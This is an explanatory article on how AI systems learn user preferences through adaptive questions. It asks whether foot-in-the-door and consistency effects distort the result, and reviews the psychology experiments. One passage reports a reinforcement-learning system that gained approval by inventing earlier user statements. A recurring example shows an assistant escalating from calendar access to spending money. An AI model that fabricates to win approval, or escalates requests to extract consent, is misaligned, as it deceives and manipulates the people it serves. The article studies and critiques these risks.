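# Foot-in-the-door, escalating commitment and self-consistency pressure when an AI system asks for feedback step by step

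## Learning what people want through a series of small questions

Stepwise elicitation means learning a person's preferences through a series of questions or small proposed changes, each chosen based on earlier answers. Market researchers have long used adaptive questionnaires to do this, and AI systems now use them to find out what kind of explanation, product or help a user would like. The elicitor is the person or system that asks the questions and chooses their order, here usually an AI system.

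The method treats answers as evidence of what the person already wanted. But psychologists have found that people are sometimes more willing to agree to a large request after agreeing to a smaller one, which they call the foot-in-the-door effect. If this also happens when an AI system asks, some of what the system records as a preference comes from its own earlier questions. The sequence effect is the part of an answer that earlier requests caused, whatever the mechanism.

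Suppose an AI assistant helps its owner run her home. In the first week it asks whether it may read her calendar, so that it can warn her of clashes. Some weeks later it asks whether it may move appointments that clash. After that it asks whether it may spend money, on a plumber or a train ticket, without checking with her first. Reading the calendar is the initial request, and spending without asking is the target request, the larger one whose acceptance is of interest. She says yes all three times, and the assistant records that she is comfortable delegating purchases. She might have refused if it had asked about money in the first week.

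*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a user study in which participants answered 20 questions about which data they would let an AI agent have. In five of the questions, the agent requested data it did not need.

### The elicitation loop

Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility*, divide the procedure into five steps:

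1. The elicitor starts with the set of all preferences that the person might hold.
2. It designs a comparison between two options, A and B.
3. The person picks one.
4. The elicitor strikes out every candidate preference that would have led to the other choice.
5. If the remaining set is small enough, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Suppose the household assistant needs to learn how much its owner values an hour of free time. It proposes a delivery that costs $30 and saves her two hours. She accepts, so an hour is worth at least $15 to her. It then proposes an errand service that costs $60 and also saves two hours. She declines, which puts the value between $15 and $30, and the next proposal can split that range. When options differ in several features (time, money, privacy), Wei and colleagues give each feature a weight and score an option by the weighted sum of its features. Each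 answer then rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible weights.

Other systems assign probabilities to candidates instead of striking them out. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CAPE, which first learns from complete preference profiles which tastes tend to go together. For a new user, it starts with the probabilities for people in general and revises them after each answer. One version picks the next question by how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty. In one example, two simulated users want to know why someone might walk to work. CAPE asks both to rate how much they like a conversational tone, from 1 to 5. It then asks the user who answers 5 about humour and the user who answers 1 about formal definitions.

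After five questions, CAPE closed 80.8% of the gap between a generic reply and one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences, averaged over four subject areas. A competing system trained by trial and error to ask questions closed 68.5%. But assuming average tastes, without asking anything, closed about 75%, so CAPE's questions added only about 6 percentage points.

Choosing questions adaptively can also greatly shorten a questionnaire. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and values. The method stopped after about 8 of 131 available questions, and the answers gave 93.5% of the improvement in prediction that a respondent's full set of answers would have given.

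### Why designers favour small steps

People find it easier to make a small, concrete choice than to answer an open question. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) write in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* that asking users to put their wishes into a written instruction can be "cognitively demanding and imprecise for complex tastes". Their system, UserAlign, shows users two finished texts or images and asks which is better. One is the current favourite, and the other is the candidate that could still beat it by the largest margin.

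However, concrete comparisons may suit people better once they have a clearer idea of what they want. Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When and How to Ask*, surveyed 328 people about imagined conversations with a recommendation system. Early on, when wishes were vague, most respondents chose questions about general attributes such as film genre. As the wishes became clearer, they moved towards comparing particular items.

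People also don't need to know everything they want in advance. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) models the conversation as a series of decisions in which the system either asks about one more attribute or stops and answers, because users often cannot articulate their needs. A small study by Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), *Beyond expert users*, supports this. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and participants could answer directly or first request examples or an explanation. Every participant requested help with at least one feature. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. They may not have held those preferences beforehand, since people often construct a preference while answering.

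Starting with a small step also limits the damage from mistakes while the owner finds out how well the household assistant works. If it misreads her calendar, she gets a useless warning and can withdraw the permission, whereas a mistaken purchase costs her money. Wrong answers to an elicitor's questions can be harder to undo. If a method assumes that people never answer wrongly and permanently rules out candidates, one wrong answer eliminates the true preference, and no later answer can restore it. UserAlign also treats answers as "consistent and noise-free", because this lets it finish sooner, but it falls back on a best-fitting estimate when the answers contradict one another so badly that no candidate survives.

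### From comparisons to approval

The same kind of answer plays a part in training the language models behind most AI assistants. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses and marks the better one. A reward model is a program that learns from many such marks to give any response a score that predicts what people would prefer. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

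P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the language model to produce responses to which the reward model gives higher scores.

RLHF is one case of optimization against approval, which means changing a system to raise some measure of people's approval of it. The measure may be a reward model's score, the number of thumbs-up, or the share of proposals that users accept. Such training rewards approval regardless of how the system obtained it, which can favour tactics nobody intended. Bose and colleagues saw a crude example with a simulated user who elaborated on every answer. The system trained by reinforcement learning invented earlier statements by the user, and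 the simulator accepted them.

### The order-independence assumption

These methods all assume that a person's answer reflects a preference and would have been the same if the questions had come in a different order. For the household assistant, this means assuming that an owner who allows spending after granting two smaller permissions would also have allowed it in the first week.

Wei and colleagues write the strong form down as a formal premise: each person has "a unique true utility function" and answers by it without error. Elsewhere the assumption sits in the arithmetic. CAPE's updating rule multiplies the starting probabilities by one factor for each answer. A similar system for choosing investments, which Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*, describe, adds one term per answer to a running score. Products and sums come out the same in any order. Each factor or term depends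 on the question and on the person's preferences, and on nothing the person agreed to earlier:

P(answer | question, preferences, earlier answers) = P(answer | question, preferences)

The elicitor's choice of question does depend on earlier answers. Only the person is supposed to be free of their influence.

Ordinary carelessness does not break this assumption. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When errors are as likely to be too high as too low, collecting more answers averages them out. But a sequence effect biases people who get the same sequence in the same direction, so collecting more answers through that sequence does not remove the bias. Adaptive questioning makes the problem harder to see, because people who say yes get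 different follow-up questions from people who say no, and their preferences become hard to separate from the effects of question order.

The published tests of these systems could not have detected such an effect. Xu and colleagues tested VISTA by looking up each respondent's answers in an existing survey, so no respondents were asked the questions in VISTA's order. Bose and colleagues used simulated users with fixed preference profiles, and say that they did not test noisy, inconsistent or changing preferences. Tiwari and colleagues used simulated investors and left trials with people to future work.

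Direct studies of question order have found mixed results. In a two-question survey analysed in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024), asking the first question before the second lowered the stated answer to the second by about half a scale point. The order only weakly influenced the ideal answer inferred for each respondent, and acted mainly by changing how much weight the respondent gave each question. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) reports a check for order effects in a Facebook survey with randomly ordered questions. Some answers depended on whether the question came early or late, but the effects were small, and the analysis found no large, persistent interactions between particular questions. These results are reassuring for opinion surveys, but they are weaker evidence about a chain of growing permissions, in which each yes commits the person to something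 and prepares the next request.

Researchers sometimes count on earlier questions to influence later answers. Participants in the data-permission study first answered questions about how important privacy was to them and what worried them most about it, which were meant to prime them for what followed.

Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumption is roughly right when people understand the question in the same way, already hold stable views, and can answer in a form that doesn't distort those views. Choosing between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one plausibly meets these conditions, but deciding how much freedom to give a machine one has owned for a month probably does not, since few people will have a settled view. People can also change their answers for good reasons. An owner who has watched the assistant move appointments for weeks without a mistake has learned something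 relevant to whether she should trust it with money.

### How to measure the difference a sequence makes

Researchers can't tell from one owner's answer whether the sequence changed it, because they can't see how she would have answered without the sequence. Instead, they compare groups. Suppose they randomly assign 100 of 200 owners to receive all three requests and the other 100, the direct-request control group, to receive only the request about spending. Because of the random assignment, the groups should be alike on average in income, trust in technology and everything else, so a difference in acceptance comes from either the sequence or chance.

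Researchers can randomize order in the same way. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) studied how people would prioritize COVID-19 patients. One randomly chosen group answered comparisons picked by an algorithm, then comparisons picked at random. The other group started with the random ones. Both groups answered "memory-cleansing" questions between the two sets.

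With a direct-request control, researchers cannot separate the effect of having already agreed from the effect of what the owners learned along the way. To do that, they need an information-only control, a group that gets the same contact and information without having to agree to anything before the target request.

The figures below are invented.

| Group | Accept spending | Refuse | Acceptance rate | Odds of accepting |
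|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of three requests | 40 | 60 | 40% | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Direct-request control | 25 | 75 | 25% | 25/75 = 0.33 |

Studies report such a result in several ways:

- The percentage-point difference is 40 − 25 = 15. For every 100 people who go through the sequence, about 15 more accept.
- The ratio of rates is 40/25 = 1.6, so acceptance is 1.6 times as common after the sequence.
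- The odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's: 0.67/0.33 = 2. It does not mean that people are twice as likely to accept, though readers often take it that way. When acceptance is common, the odds ratio lies further from 1 than the ratio of rates.
- The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. It would be 0 if both groups accepted equally often, and 1 if everyone in the sequence group accepted and everyone in the control refused. Here it is (40 × 75 − 60 × 25) / √(100 × 100 × 65 × 135), or about 0.16.

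An r of 0.16 and an odds ratio of 2 describe the same 200 people here, although the r looks negligible by comparison. When the groups are equal in size and overall acceptance is near one half, r is close to the difference in acceptance rates written as a decimal. When acceptance is rare, the same odds ratio corresponds to a much smaller r. If 2 people in 100 accepted after the sequence and 1 in 100 without it, the odds ratio would again be about 2, but the difference would be one percentage point and r about 0.04.

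In an experiment of this size, chance remains a serious alternative explanation for the 15-point difference. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 28 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

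## The foot-in-the-door effect and how large it is

The foot-in-the-door effect is that people agree to a request more often when a smaller request comes first than when they are asked directly. Psychologists have measured this difference since the 1960s, mostly by having one stranger ask another for help. They find an effect on average, but it is usually much smaller than in the famous early experiments and varies a lot between studies.

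### Familiarity, persuasion and door-in-the-face

Familiarity with the asker can produce the same pattern. People help someone they have dealt with before more readily than a stranger, and by the second request the asker is no longer a stranger. The owner of the household assistant may let it spend money only because she is used to having it around. If so, weeks of contact without any request would have had the same effect.

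Ordinary persuasion can also make people more likely to agree to the larger request. Someone asked to display a sign about safe driving is also reminded that roads are dangerous, and may agree to a larger request about road safety because she now cares more about it. A control group that receives only the larger request doesn't, by itself, rule out familiarity or persuasion.

Door-in-the-face reverses the order of the requests. The asker starts with a request so large that most people refuse, then makes the smaller target request. The usual explanation is reciprocity, because the retreat looks like a concession and people feel they owe one in return. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique in 1975. *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, by Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, reports a replication of their experiment in Germany. The replicators approached 410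 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost exactly the original pattern, according to *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, their own account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

Across many experiments, the technique has a modest effect. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports a correlation of r = .14 for agreeing to a request (89 comparisons) and r = .08 for then carrying it out (53 comparisons).

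An adaptive elicitor could set off both effects. If the household assistant proposes a larger permission after each yes and a smaller one after each no, owners who keep agreeing go through a foot-in-the-door sequence, and owners who refuse go through something like a door-in-the-face sequence. The refused request in door-in-the-face experiments, however, is usually far more extreme than anything a sensible assistant would propose. If both effects carried over, both groups would be more likely to accept, and the assistant would record more willingness than if it had asked directly.

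### Freedman and Fraser's experiments

The psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first experiments on the effect in 1966. In the first, a caller telephoned housewives on behalf of a consumer organization. The target request was an intrusive one, to let several men into their homes to list and classify all their household products. The initial request, made a few days earlier, was to answer some questions about the soaps they used. The experiment had four groups of 36 women.

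| First call | Accepted the visit | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the questions about soap | 19 of 36 | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but the caller postponed the questions | 12 of 36 | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organization, with no request | 10 of 36 | 27.8% |
| No first call (direct-request control) | 8 of 36 | 22.2% |

Women who had answered the questions accepted the visit 30.6 percentage points more often than women in the direct-request control. Contact alone added 5.6 points, so familiarity seems to explain a small part of the difference. Agreeing to answer the questions, without answering any, added 11.1 points.

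The contact group comes close to an information-only control, and the same arrangement of groups could help to audit an AI elicitor. But only the women who answered the organization's questions learned that the questions were few and concerned soap, and that nothing bad followed. Some of the remaining 25 points may therefore reflect a reasonable judgement that the caller was harmless, rather than pressure from having agreed.

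In the second experiment, the target request was to put up a large billboard in the front yard telling drivers to be careful. Two weeks earlier, four groups had received a small request, either to display a little sign or to sign a petition. The sign or petition supported either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

| Initial request | Same issue as the billboard | Same kind of task | Accepted the billboard |
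|---|---|---|---|
| Sign about safe driving | Yes | Yes | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Petition about safe driving | Yes | No | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
| Sign about keeping California beautiful | No | Yes | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | No | No | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None (direct-request control) | – | – | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

A different person made the target request each time and gave no hint of a connection with the first visitor, so familiarity with the asker cannot explain the result. Persuasion about road safety also does not easily explain the fourth row, where a petition about scenery nearly tripled acceptance of a billboard about driving. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who had agreed once began to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things, but this explanation needs separate evidence.

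### Weaknesses of the 1966 evidence

The groups were small, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 30.6-point difference in the first experiment runs from about 9 to 52 points. The comparison between answering the questions and merely hearing about the organization matters most for ruling out familiarity as the explanation, and its result is borderline. With the usual correction for small samples, a difference at least that large would occur about 5.5% of the time if the two groups did not really differ. The difference between answering and only agreeing to answer is less certain still, with an interval of about −3 to 42 points.

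The second experiment has the same problem. In its four sequence groups combined, 49 of 88 people accepted the billboard, compared with 4 of 24 controls, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But when the groups with about 47% acceptance are each compared with the controls, the p-values are close to the conventional 5% threshold. The difference between the safe-driving sign group (76.0%) and the safe-driving petition group (47.8%) is not significant at that threshold. So the data give much stronger support to the claim that a small first request increased acceptance than to the claim that a matching one increased it more.

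Even these calculations overstate the strength of the evidence from the second experiment, because they assume that residents responded independently. Freedman and Fraser assigned whole blocks to a single condition, and neighbours tend to have similar incomes, front-yard sizes and feelings about traffic. They also talk to one another. If a child had recently been hurt on one street, everyone living there might have welcomed the billboard, and their agreement would have looked like an effect of the small request they had received.

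In the first experiment, the caller knew which group each woman belonged to. A caller who expects a yes may unintentionally sound warmer or wait longer before accepting a refusal. Later researchers could avoid this by having one person make the initial request and another, who did not know the participant's group, make the target request.

Another problem, described in a post on Macmillan Learning's community site, is that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had approached in the second experiment, including those who had not agreed to the small request. They reported that about the same share of people agreed to it in every group, but not what that share was. Secondary sources often say that nearly everyone agreed, but the post's writer could not find that in the paper.

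Counting everyone was still the right way to measure what the small request did. Suppose 100 people receive the small request and it has no influence at all. Twenty of them refuse every request, and 20 of the other 80 accept the target request. The acceptance rate is 20%, the same as in a control group. If the researchers drop the people who refused the small request, the rate becomes 20 out of 80, or 25%, which looks like a five-point effect even though the small request had no influence. Keeping the refusers avoids this error, but the results then don't show how much the effect depended on agreeing to the first request, which is supposed to be the cause.

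Finally, both experiments used causes and topics that hardly anyone objects to. Letting strangers search one's cupboards is an imposition, but answering questions about soap or supporting safe driving gives people little reason to become suspicious. Neither experiment tested what happens when people dislike the first request or see where it is leading.

### What the later experiments add up to

In the 1980s, reviewers began to combine the many later experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results of separate studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. The older meta-analyses found an overall r of about .09 to .17, though many individual studies showed no effect or a reversed one. Both 1966 experiments come out at about .32 on the same scale, if one compares the women who answered the questions with the direct-request control in the first experiment, and all four sequence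 groups with the controls in the second. The typical later effect is therefore about a quarter to a half the size of the effect that made the technique famous.

An r of .09 to .17 means that about 8 to 16 more people in every 100 accept the target request, if the groups are equal in size and about 30% of people accept overall.

Jerry Burger, who reviewed the research in 1999, reported pooled acceptance rates. After a small request 35.78% of people accepted the target, compared with 27.88% of controls, a difference of 7.9 points. He gave the result as an "odds ratio" of 1.28, but this number is the ratio of the two percentages:

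35.78 / 27.88 = 1.28

The actual odds ratio is larger:

(35.78 / 64.22) / (27.88 / 72.12) = 1.44

Both figures describe the same people, and the average effect is small by either measure. But a reader who calculates acceptance rates by treating 1.28 as a true odds ratio will underestimate the effect. Starting from 27.88%, an odds ratio of 1.28 would give an acceptance rate of only about 33%.

A small effect can matter to a system that learns from answers. Suppose 1,000 owners go through the household assistant's sequence and another 1,000 get only the question about spending. At Burger's rates, 358 of the first group and 279 of the second would accept. At least 79 of the 358 acceptances, or 22%, would exist only because of the sequence. The share would be higher if the sequence also put off some owners who would otherwise have accepted. At the rates of the first 1966 experiment, the corresponding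 minimum would be 58%. These figures are illustrations, because nobody knows whether rates from strangers asking for favours carry over to an assistant asking for permissions.

A newer meta-analysis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), found a larger average effect. It covers experiments in which people did, remembered or imagined one moral act and then had the chance to perform another. These include 37 foot-in-the-door results with prosocial requests, such as helping, volunteering or giving to charity. Some initial requests were as small as giving directions or wearing a button for a good cause.

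The average effect, measured as Hedges' g, was −0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to −0.29. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. In this coding, negative numbers mean that a good act made further good acts more likely. A second way of weighting the studies gave almost the same average, −0.43.

A g of 0.44 is equivalent to an r of about .21 and an odds ratio of about 2.2 by the standard conversions. If 30% of people accept a direct request, about 49% would accept it after a smaller one, with a confidence interval of 42% to 56%. This effect is clearly larger than the one in Burger's pooled rates.

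Part of the reason may be the choice of studies. Ferguson and colleagues left out requests without moral content, such as taking part in market research. They also required both requests to come in the same session, so that nothing in between could affect the second answer. This rules out both of Freedman and Fraser's experiments, which had gaps of a few days and two weeks between requests. The household assistant differs from the included studies in both respects, because it asks for permissions rather than good deeds and waits weeks between requests.

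The effect also varies a lot. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for chance, the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.35 across experiments. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.44, the small request makes no difference or lowers acceptance in about one experiment in ten.

Some of the many null results are probably due to small samples. Half of the prosocial foot-in-the-door results came from 74 people or fewer. With 74 people in two equal groups, a real rise in compliance from 30% to 49% would reach statistical significance only about four times in ten, so most studies of that size would miss it.

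Small studies create the opposite problem, an inflated average, if researchers publish mainly their successes. Ferguson and colleagues checked for this in several ways. A plot of effects against their precision showed no obvious gap where unsuccessful studies should be, and a regression found no clear evidence that less precise studies report larger effects. A third method, which models how likely significant and non-significant results are to appear, did find signs of missing studies. Oddly, its corrected estimate was slightly larger than the uncorrected one, at 0.47. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that they could not rule out an overestimate.

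The foot-in-the-door average may also be too high because some studies that found the opposite effect may be missing from it. Ferguson and colleagues obtained some unpublished studies, but none were foot-in-the-door experiments. They also sorted studies by what the original researchers had called them. Research on moral licensing, in which people who have just done something good feel freer to do something bad, took off in 2001. Before then, a study in which people became less helpful after a first good deed would have looked like a failed foot-in-the-door experiment and may have gone unpublished. After 2001, researchers could publish the same result as moral licensing, and it would not have lowered the foot-in-the-door average.

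The rest of their data suggest that the effect depends on something particular to foot-in-the-door experiments. They had 109 results from other studies in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to do something else good. The average effect was close to zero, so a good deed does not in general make the next one more likely. Foot-in-the-door experiments differ in that the requests grow and someone asks for help both times, but they could not test whether either feature explains the result.

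### Repeating the original study

Meta-analyses mix many procedures, but *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020) reports a direct replication of the original one, carried out in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised acceptance in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Compliance also fell between the two dates. According to the paper, no later study has matched the effect size of the 1966 experiments.

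A significant result in one year and a non-significant one in another do not establish that the effect weakened in Ukraine. Researchers would have to compare the two effects directly, and small samples make such comparisons imprecise. The general drop in compliance also makes the results harder to interpret, because a small first request can make little difference when very few people will accept the later request under any circumstances.

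Ferguson and colleagues found no sign that the effect weakened over time in the studies they pooled, which appeared between 1972 and 2018. The two findings are compatible because researchers designing new experiments can choose requests that people in their own time and place might plausibly grant, whereas a direct replication keeps requests from California in the 1960s. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* attributes its results to the procedure's closeness to everyday life. If that is right, people bring their ordinary wariness of strangers into the experiment, and the effect should vary with it.

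Replications in this area often find much smaller effects than the original studies. The best-known moral licensing experiment originally found an effect of 0.87 standard deviations, and a large replication across many laboratories found 0.15. Effects don't always shrink, since the door-in-the-face replication in Cologne found almost exactly the same result as the original. For foot-in-the-door, though, the 1966 figures are a poor guide to what a new experiment will find.

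### When no human asks

Most of this evidence comes from people who spoke to one another in person or by telephone. If the effect depends on wanting to look consistent to another person, it might disappear with an AI assistant, because users may not care how they look to it.

Nicolas Guéguen (2002) tested the effect by e-mail in *Foot-in-the-Door Technique and Computer-Mediated Communication*. Students who were first asked for a small piece of help with a computer file were later more willing to complete a long questionnaire than students who received only the questionnaire request. The effect can therefore occur through text alone. But the students believed that a person had written to them, so the experiment provides little evidence about requests made by software.

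In *Robotic Foot-in-the-Door*, Lee and Liang (2019) had a robot make the requests instead of a person. People were more likely to grant the robot's target request if it had made a smaller one first. But people may still treat a robot that talks and moves somewhat like a person, unlike a plain permission dialog on a phone.

*AI-based Chatbots in Customer Service and Their Effects on User Compliance* (Adam, Wessel and Benlian, 2021) reports the experiment closest to the case of an AI assistant. Participants used a customer-service chatbot that asked them for feedback on the service. The researchers randomly varied whether the chatbot made a small request first and, separately, whether its wording contained human-like touches. Each change made people more likely to give the feedback. The human-like touches worked partly by making the chatbot feel more like a social presence.

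All three experiments compared a sequence of requests with a single direct request, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the additional contact. The target requests were also favours that took people a little time. When the household assistant asks whether it may spend money, the owner could gain or lose depending on how well it does, and she will live with the permission for months. She may think harder about her answer than a customer thinks about a feedback form.

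None of these experiments used a large language model, which might strengthen the effect by adapting each request to the person and waiting for a good moment to make it. But people who know that a program is asking may feel no need to be consistent, or may become suspicious as its requests grow. These experiments don't show which of these matters more.

If the true acceptance rates were Burger's 35.78% and 27.88%, a new experiment would need about 540 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result, compared with the 36 per group that Freedman and Fraser had.

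## Self-perception, consistency and commitment as explanations

Suppose the owner of the household assistant would have refused in the first week to let it spend money, but later agreed because she had already granted it two other permissions. She may have concluded from those permissions that she likes to delegate. She may have wanted her answers to fit together. Or she may have felt that she had started something with this assistant and ought to continue. People often call all three "consistency", but they differ in when an earlier yes should affect a later answer.

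### Three meanings of consistency

The psychologist Daryl Bem set out self-perception theory in 1967 and 1972. He argued that when people's feelings about something are weak or unclear, they infer their attitude much as an observer would, from what they did and the circumstances. For example, a woman who signs a petition without being pressed or paid concludes that she must care about the cause. She is then more likely to agree to a larger request for the same cause, because it fits how she sees herself. Dolinski (2009) notes in *People in a freezer* that this is psychologists' most common explanation of the foot-in-the-door effect.

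Self-consistency pressure is the pull to make a new answer fit one's earlier answers or acts more closely than the reasons for the new answer justify. People can feel it without changing how they see themselves, but they must remember the earlier answer. Some people feel this pull more than others. In 1995 Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom published the preference-for-consistency scale, a questionnaire that measures how much people want to be consistent, to look consistent to others, and other people to be consistent. If self-consistency pressure explains the foot-in-the-door effect, the effect should be strongest in people with high scores.

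Commitment here means an obligation to a person or a course of action. An owner who has agreed with her assistant to automate the household may accept each further step because it is part of the plan, even if she doesn't think of herself as a delegator or care whether she looks consistent. Psychologists also use commitment to explain low-balling, in which someone worsens the terms of a deal after the other person has agreed to it.

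The table shows what should happen to the foot-in-the-door effect if only one of these were at work.

| What changes | Self-perception | Self-consistency pressure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else makes the target request | The effect remains | It remains for people who want to be consistent in their own eyes, and shrinks for people who care how they look to the first asker | It disappears, unless the new request belongs to the same plan |
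| The person receives money for the initial act | It shrinks, because the money explains the act | It may shrink, because refusing unpaid work does not contradict accepting paid work | It depends on whether the payment settles the matter |
| The person promises to act but has not yet done so | It is smaller than after acting | A promise is enough | A promise is enough, and may bind more while it is unkept |
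| Days or weeks pass | It lasts as long as the new self-image | It fades as people forget their first answer, and a reminder restores it | It lasts until the person has done what she took on |

Many of these predictions overlap, so a single result rarely decides between the explanations. Jerry Burger, whose 1999 review supplied the acceptance rates in the previous section, concluded that no single process was responsible. He identified six that a small first request can set off:

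- Self-perception can raise acceptance by changing how people see themselves.
- A need for consistency can raise it in people who have that need.
- Commitment can raise it when the target request continues the first one.
- Attributions, the reasons people give themselves for having agreed, can raise it or lower it. "I care about this" carries over to the next request, while "she was standing at my door" does not.
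- Conformity works through what people learn about others. Hearing that few others agree to such requests lowers acceptance.
- Reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom, lowers it.

If Burger is right, the overall effect is the net result of some processes that raise acceptance and others that lower it. That would help explain why the effect varies so much between experiments. It also makes the account hard to refute, since some mixture of six processes can fit almost any result. The useful tests therefore change one condition at a time.

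### A different asker, or the same one straight away

In Freedman and Fraser's billboard experiment, acceptance rose even though a different person made the second request. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) tested participants who had agreed to a small request. These participants heard a larger request either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone else. They accepted it more often than a control group that heard only the larger request, except when the same person asked again immediately. In that case, they accepted less often than the control group.

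Acceptance rose with a new asker, so the effect does not depend on an obligation to one particular person. The small request backfired only when the same person made the second request right after the first. This reversal does not fit well with the idea that people want to look consistent to the asker, since that wish should be strongest in front of someone who has just heard them say yes. Self-perception alone does not explain it either, because the participants had just done the thing from which they were supposed to infer their helpfulness. Reactance would explain it, since a second request so soon after the first makes the tactic easy to see. A simpler explanation, that participants felt they had done their share for that person that day, would also fit.

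The reversal does not always happen. Acceptance rose on average in the single-session experiments that Ferguson and colleagues pooled, and in Adam and colleagues' experiment, where the same customer-service chatbot made both requests. A short delay may therefore be harmful only when the second request feels like an imposition, and a chatbot's feedback form may not feel like one.

### Acting, promising and how much the first request involves

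In Freedman and Fraser's first experiment, answering the questions about soap raised acceptance of the larger request more than only agreeing to answer them. Burger's pooled comparison also showed a larger effect when people had carried out the initial request than when they had only promised to. This favours self-perception, because an act is better evidence about oneself than a promise. If people only wanted to keep their answers consistent, agreeing should have had nearly the same effect.

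The amount of involvement also matters. Burger's acceptance rate of 35.8% is for initial requests that involved people only a little. After more involving requests, 44.0% agreed to the target request, which doubles the effect from about 8 percentage points to about 16. Someone who has spent half an hour on a cause has more reason to conclude that she cares about it than someone who has spent half a minute.

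But she has also put more into it, which may make her feel more committed, and she has spent longer with the asker. Pooled comparisons also mix studies with different requests and participants, so involvement may not be the only thing that differed. A field experiment by Dillard (1990), *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, varied both the size of the initial request and whether people carried it out or only agreed to it. Dillard concluded that people may well infer something about themselves from a first request, but had reservations about self-perception in the strict sense.

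### Payment and labels

Payment gives people an outside reason for what they did, so it should stop them from drawing conclusions about themselves. Burger and Caldwell (2003) tested this with a petition about homelessness in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*. As Dolinski describes it, each participant sat with an accomplice posing as another participant. While the experimenter was out of the room fetching forgotten materials, the accomplice asked for support for homeless people. The experimenter returned with questionnaires, including one that asked participants how altruistic they were.

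Participants who received a dollar for signing rated themselves as less altruistic than those who signed for nothing. Two days later, a different experimenter telephoned to ask for help with a canned food drive, and the paid participants agreed less often. Other participants, who were told that they were helpful people, rated themselves as more altruistic and volunteered more often than those who were not.

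According to Dolinski, earlier payment experiments had also found a weaker effect, as had an experiment in which a disabled person made the first request. Participants in that experiment could attribute their agreement to the rule that everyone helps in such a case, so they learned little about themselves from agreeing.

Labels can increase or decrease later giving. Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, sent canvassers to collect for one charity and then for another. During the first collection, the canvassers told some donors that they were charitable and some refusers that they were uncharitable. In the second, labeled donors gave more than unlabeled donors, and labeled refusers gave less than unlabeled refusers. A refusal can therefore also affect how someone responds to the next request, at least when another person comments on it.

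These experiments support the claim that a changed self-image changes later behaviour. They give less support to the claim that an ordinary small request changes the self-image, because a label adds another person's opinion to the act. The payment result is closer to the ordinary case, but it could also occur because someone who takes a dollar for a signature regards the matter as a completed transaction.

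### Measuring the change in self-image

If self-perception causes the effect, the small request should change how people describe themselves, and people whose descriptions change most should accept the target request most often. Burger and Caldwell reported this pattern, and in their analysis, changes in self-concept accounted for the changes in compliance.

In *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, Gorassini and Olson (1995) found that participants rated themselves as more helpful when their small favour earned them approval, and as less helpful when they learned that everyone else was doing the favour too. But these ratings did not predict who went on to accept the large request, although the self-perception explanation implies they should. The women already saw themselves as more helpful than the men did before the experiment began, and this difference did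 predict acceptance.

That last finding also bears on Burger and Caldwell's analysis. They controlled which payments and labels participants received, but not how participants saw themselves. People who were already generous may have both rated themselves as altruistic and joined the food drive, regardless of what happened in the laboratory. Self-ratings could therefore be linked to later acceptance even if the small request did nothing to create that link. However, a few questions about helpfulness measure self-image only roughly, so Gorassini and Olson could have missed a small change that did matter.

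Dolinski knew of only one study, Burger and Caldwell's, that had shown both the change in self-image and its effect on compliance. He also pointed out that researchers had found such changes immediately after the first request but not the next day. The new self-image may fade quickly, or people may form it only because a questionnaire asks them to think about how altruistic they are.

His main objection concerns what happens between the two requests. Twelve students kept a diary for four days of every request anyone made of them, from telling someone the time to lending lecture notes. They received an average of 9.3 requests a day and granted 76%. Another twelve students sent a text message after every request for three days. They reported 11.8 requests a day and granted 62%. The students granted and refused requests in no particular order.

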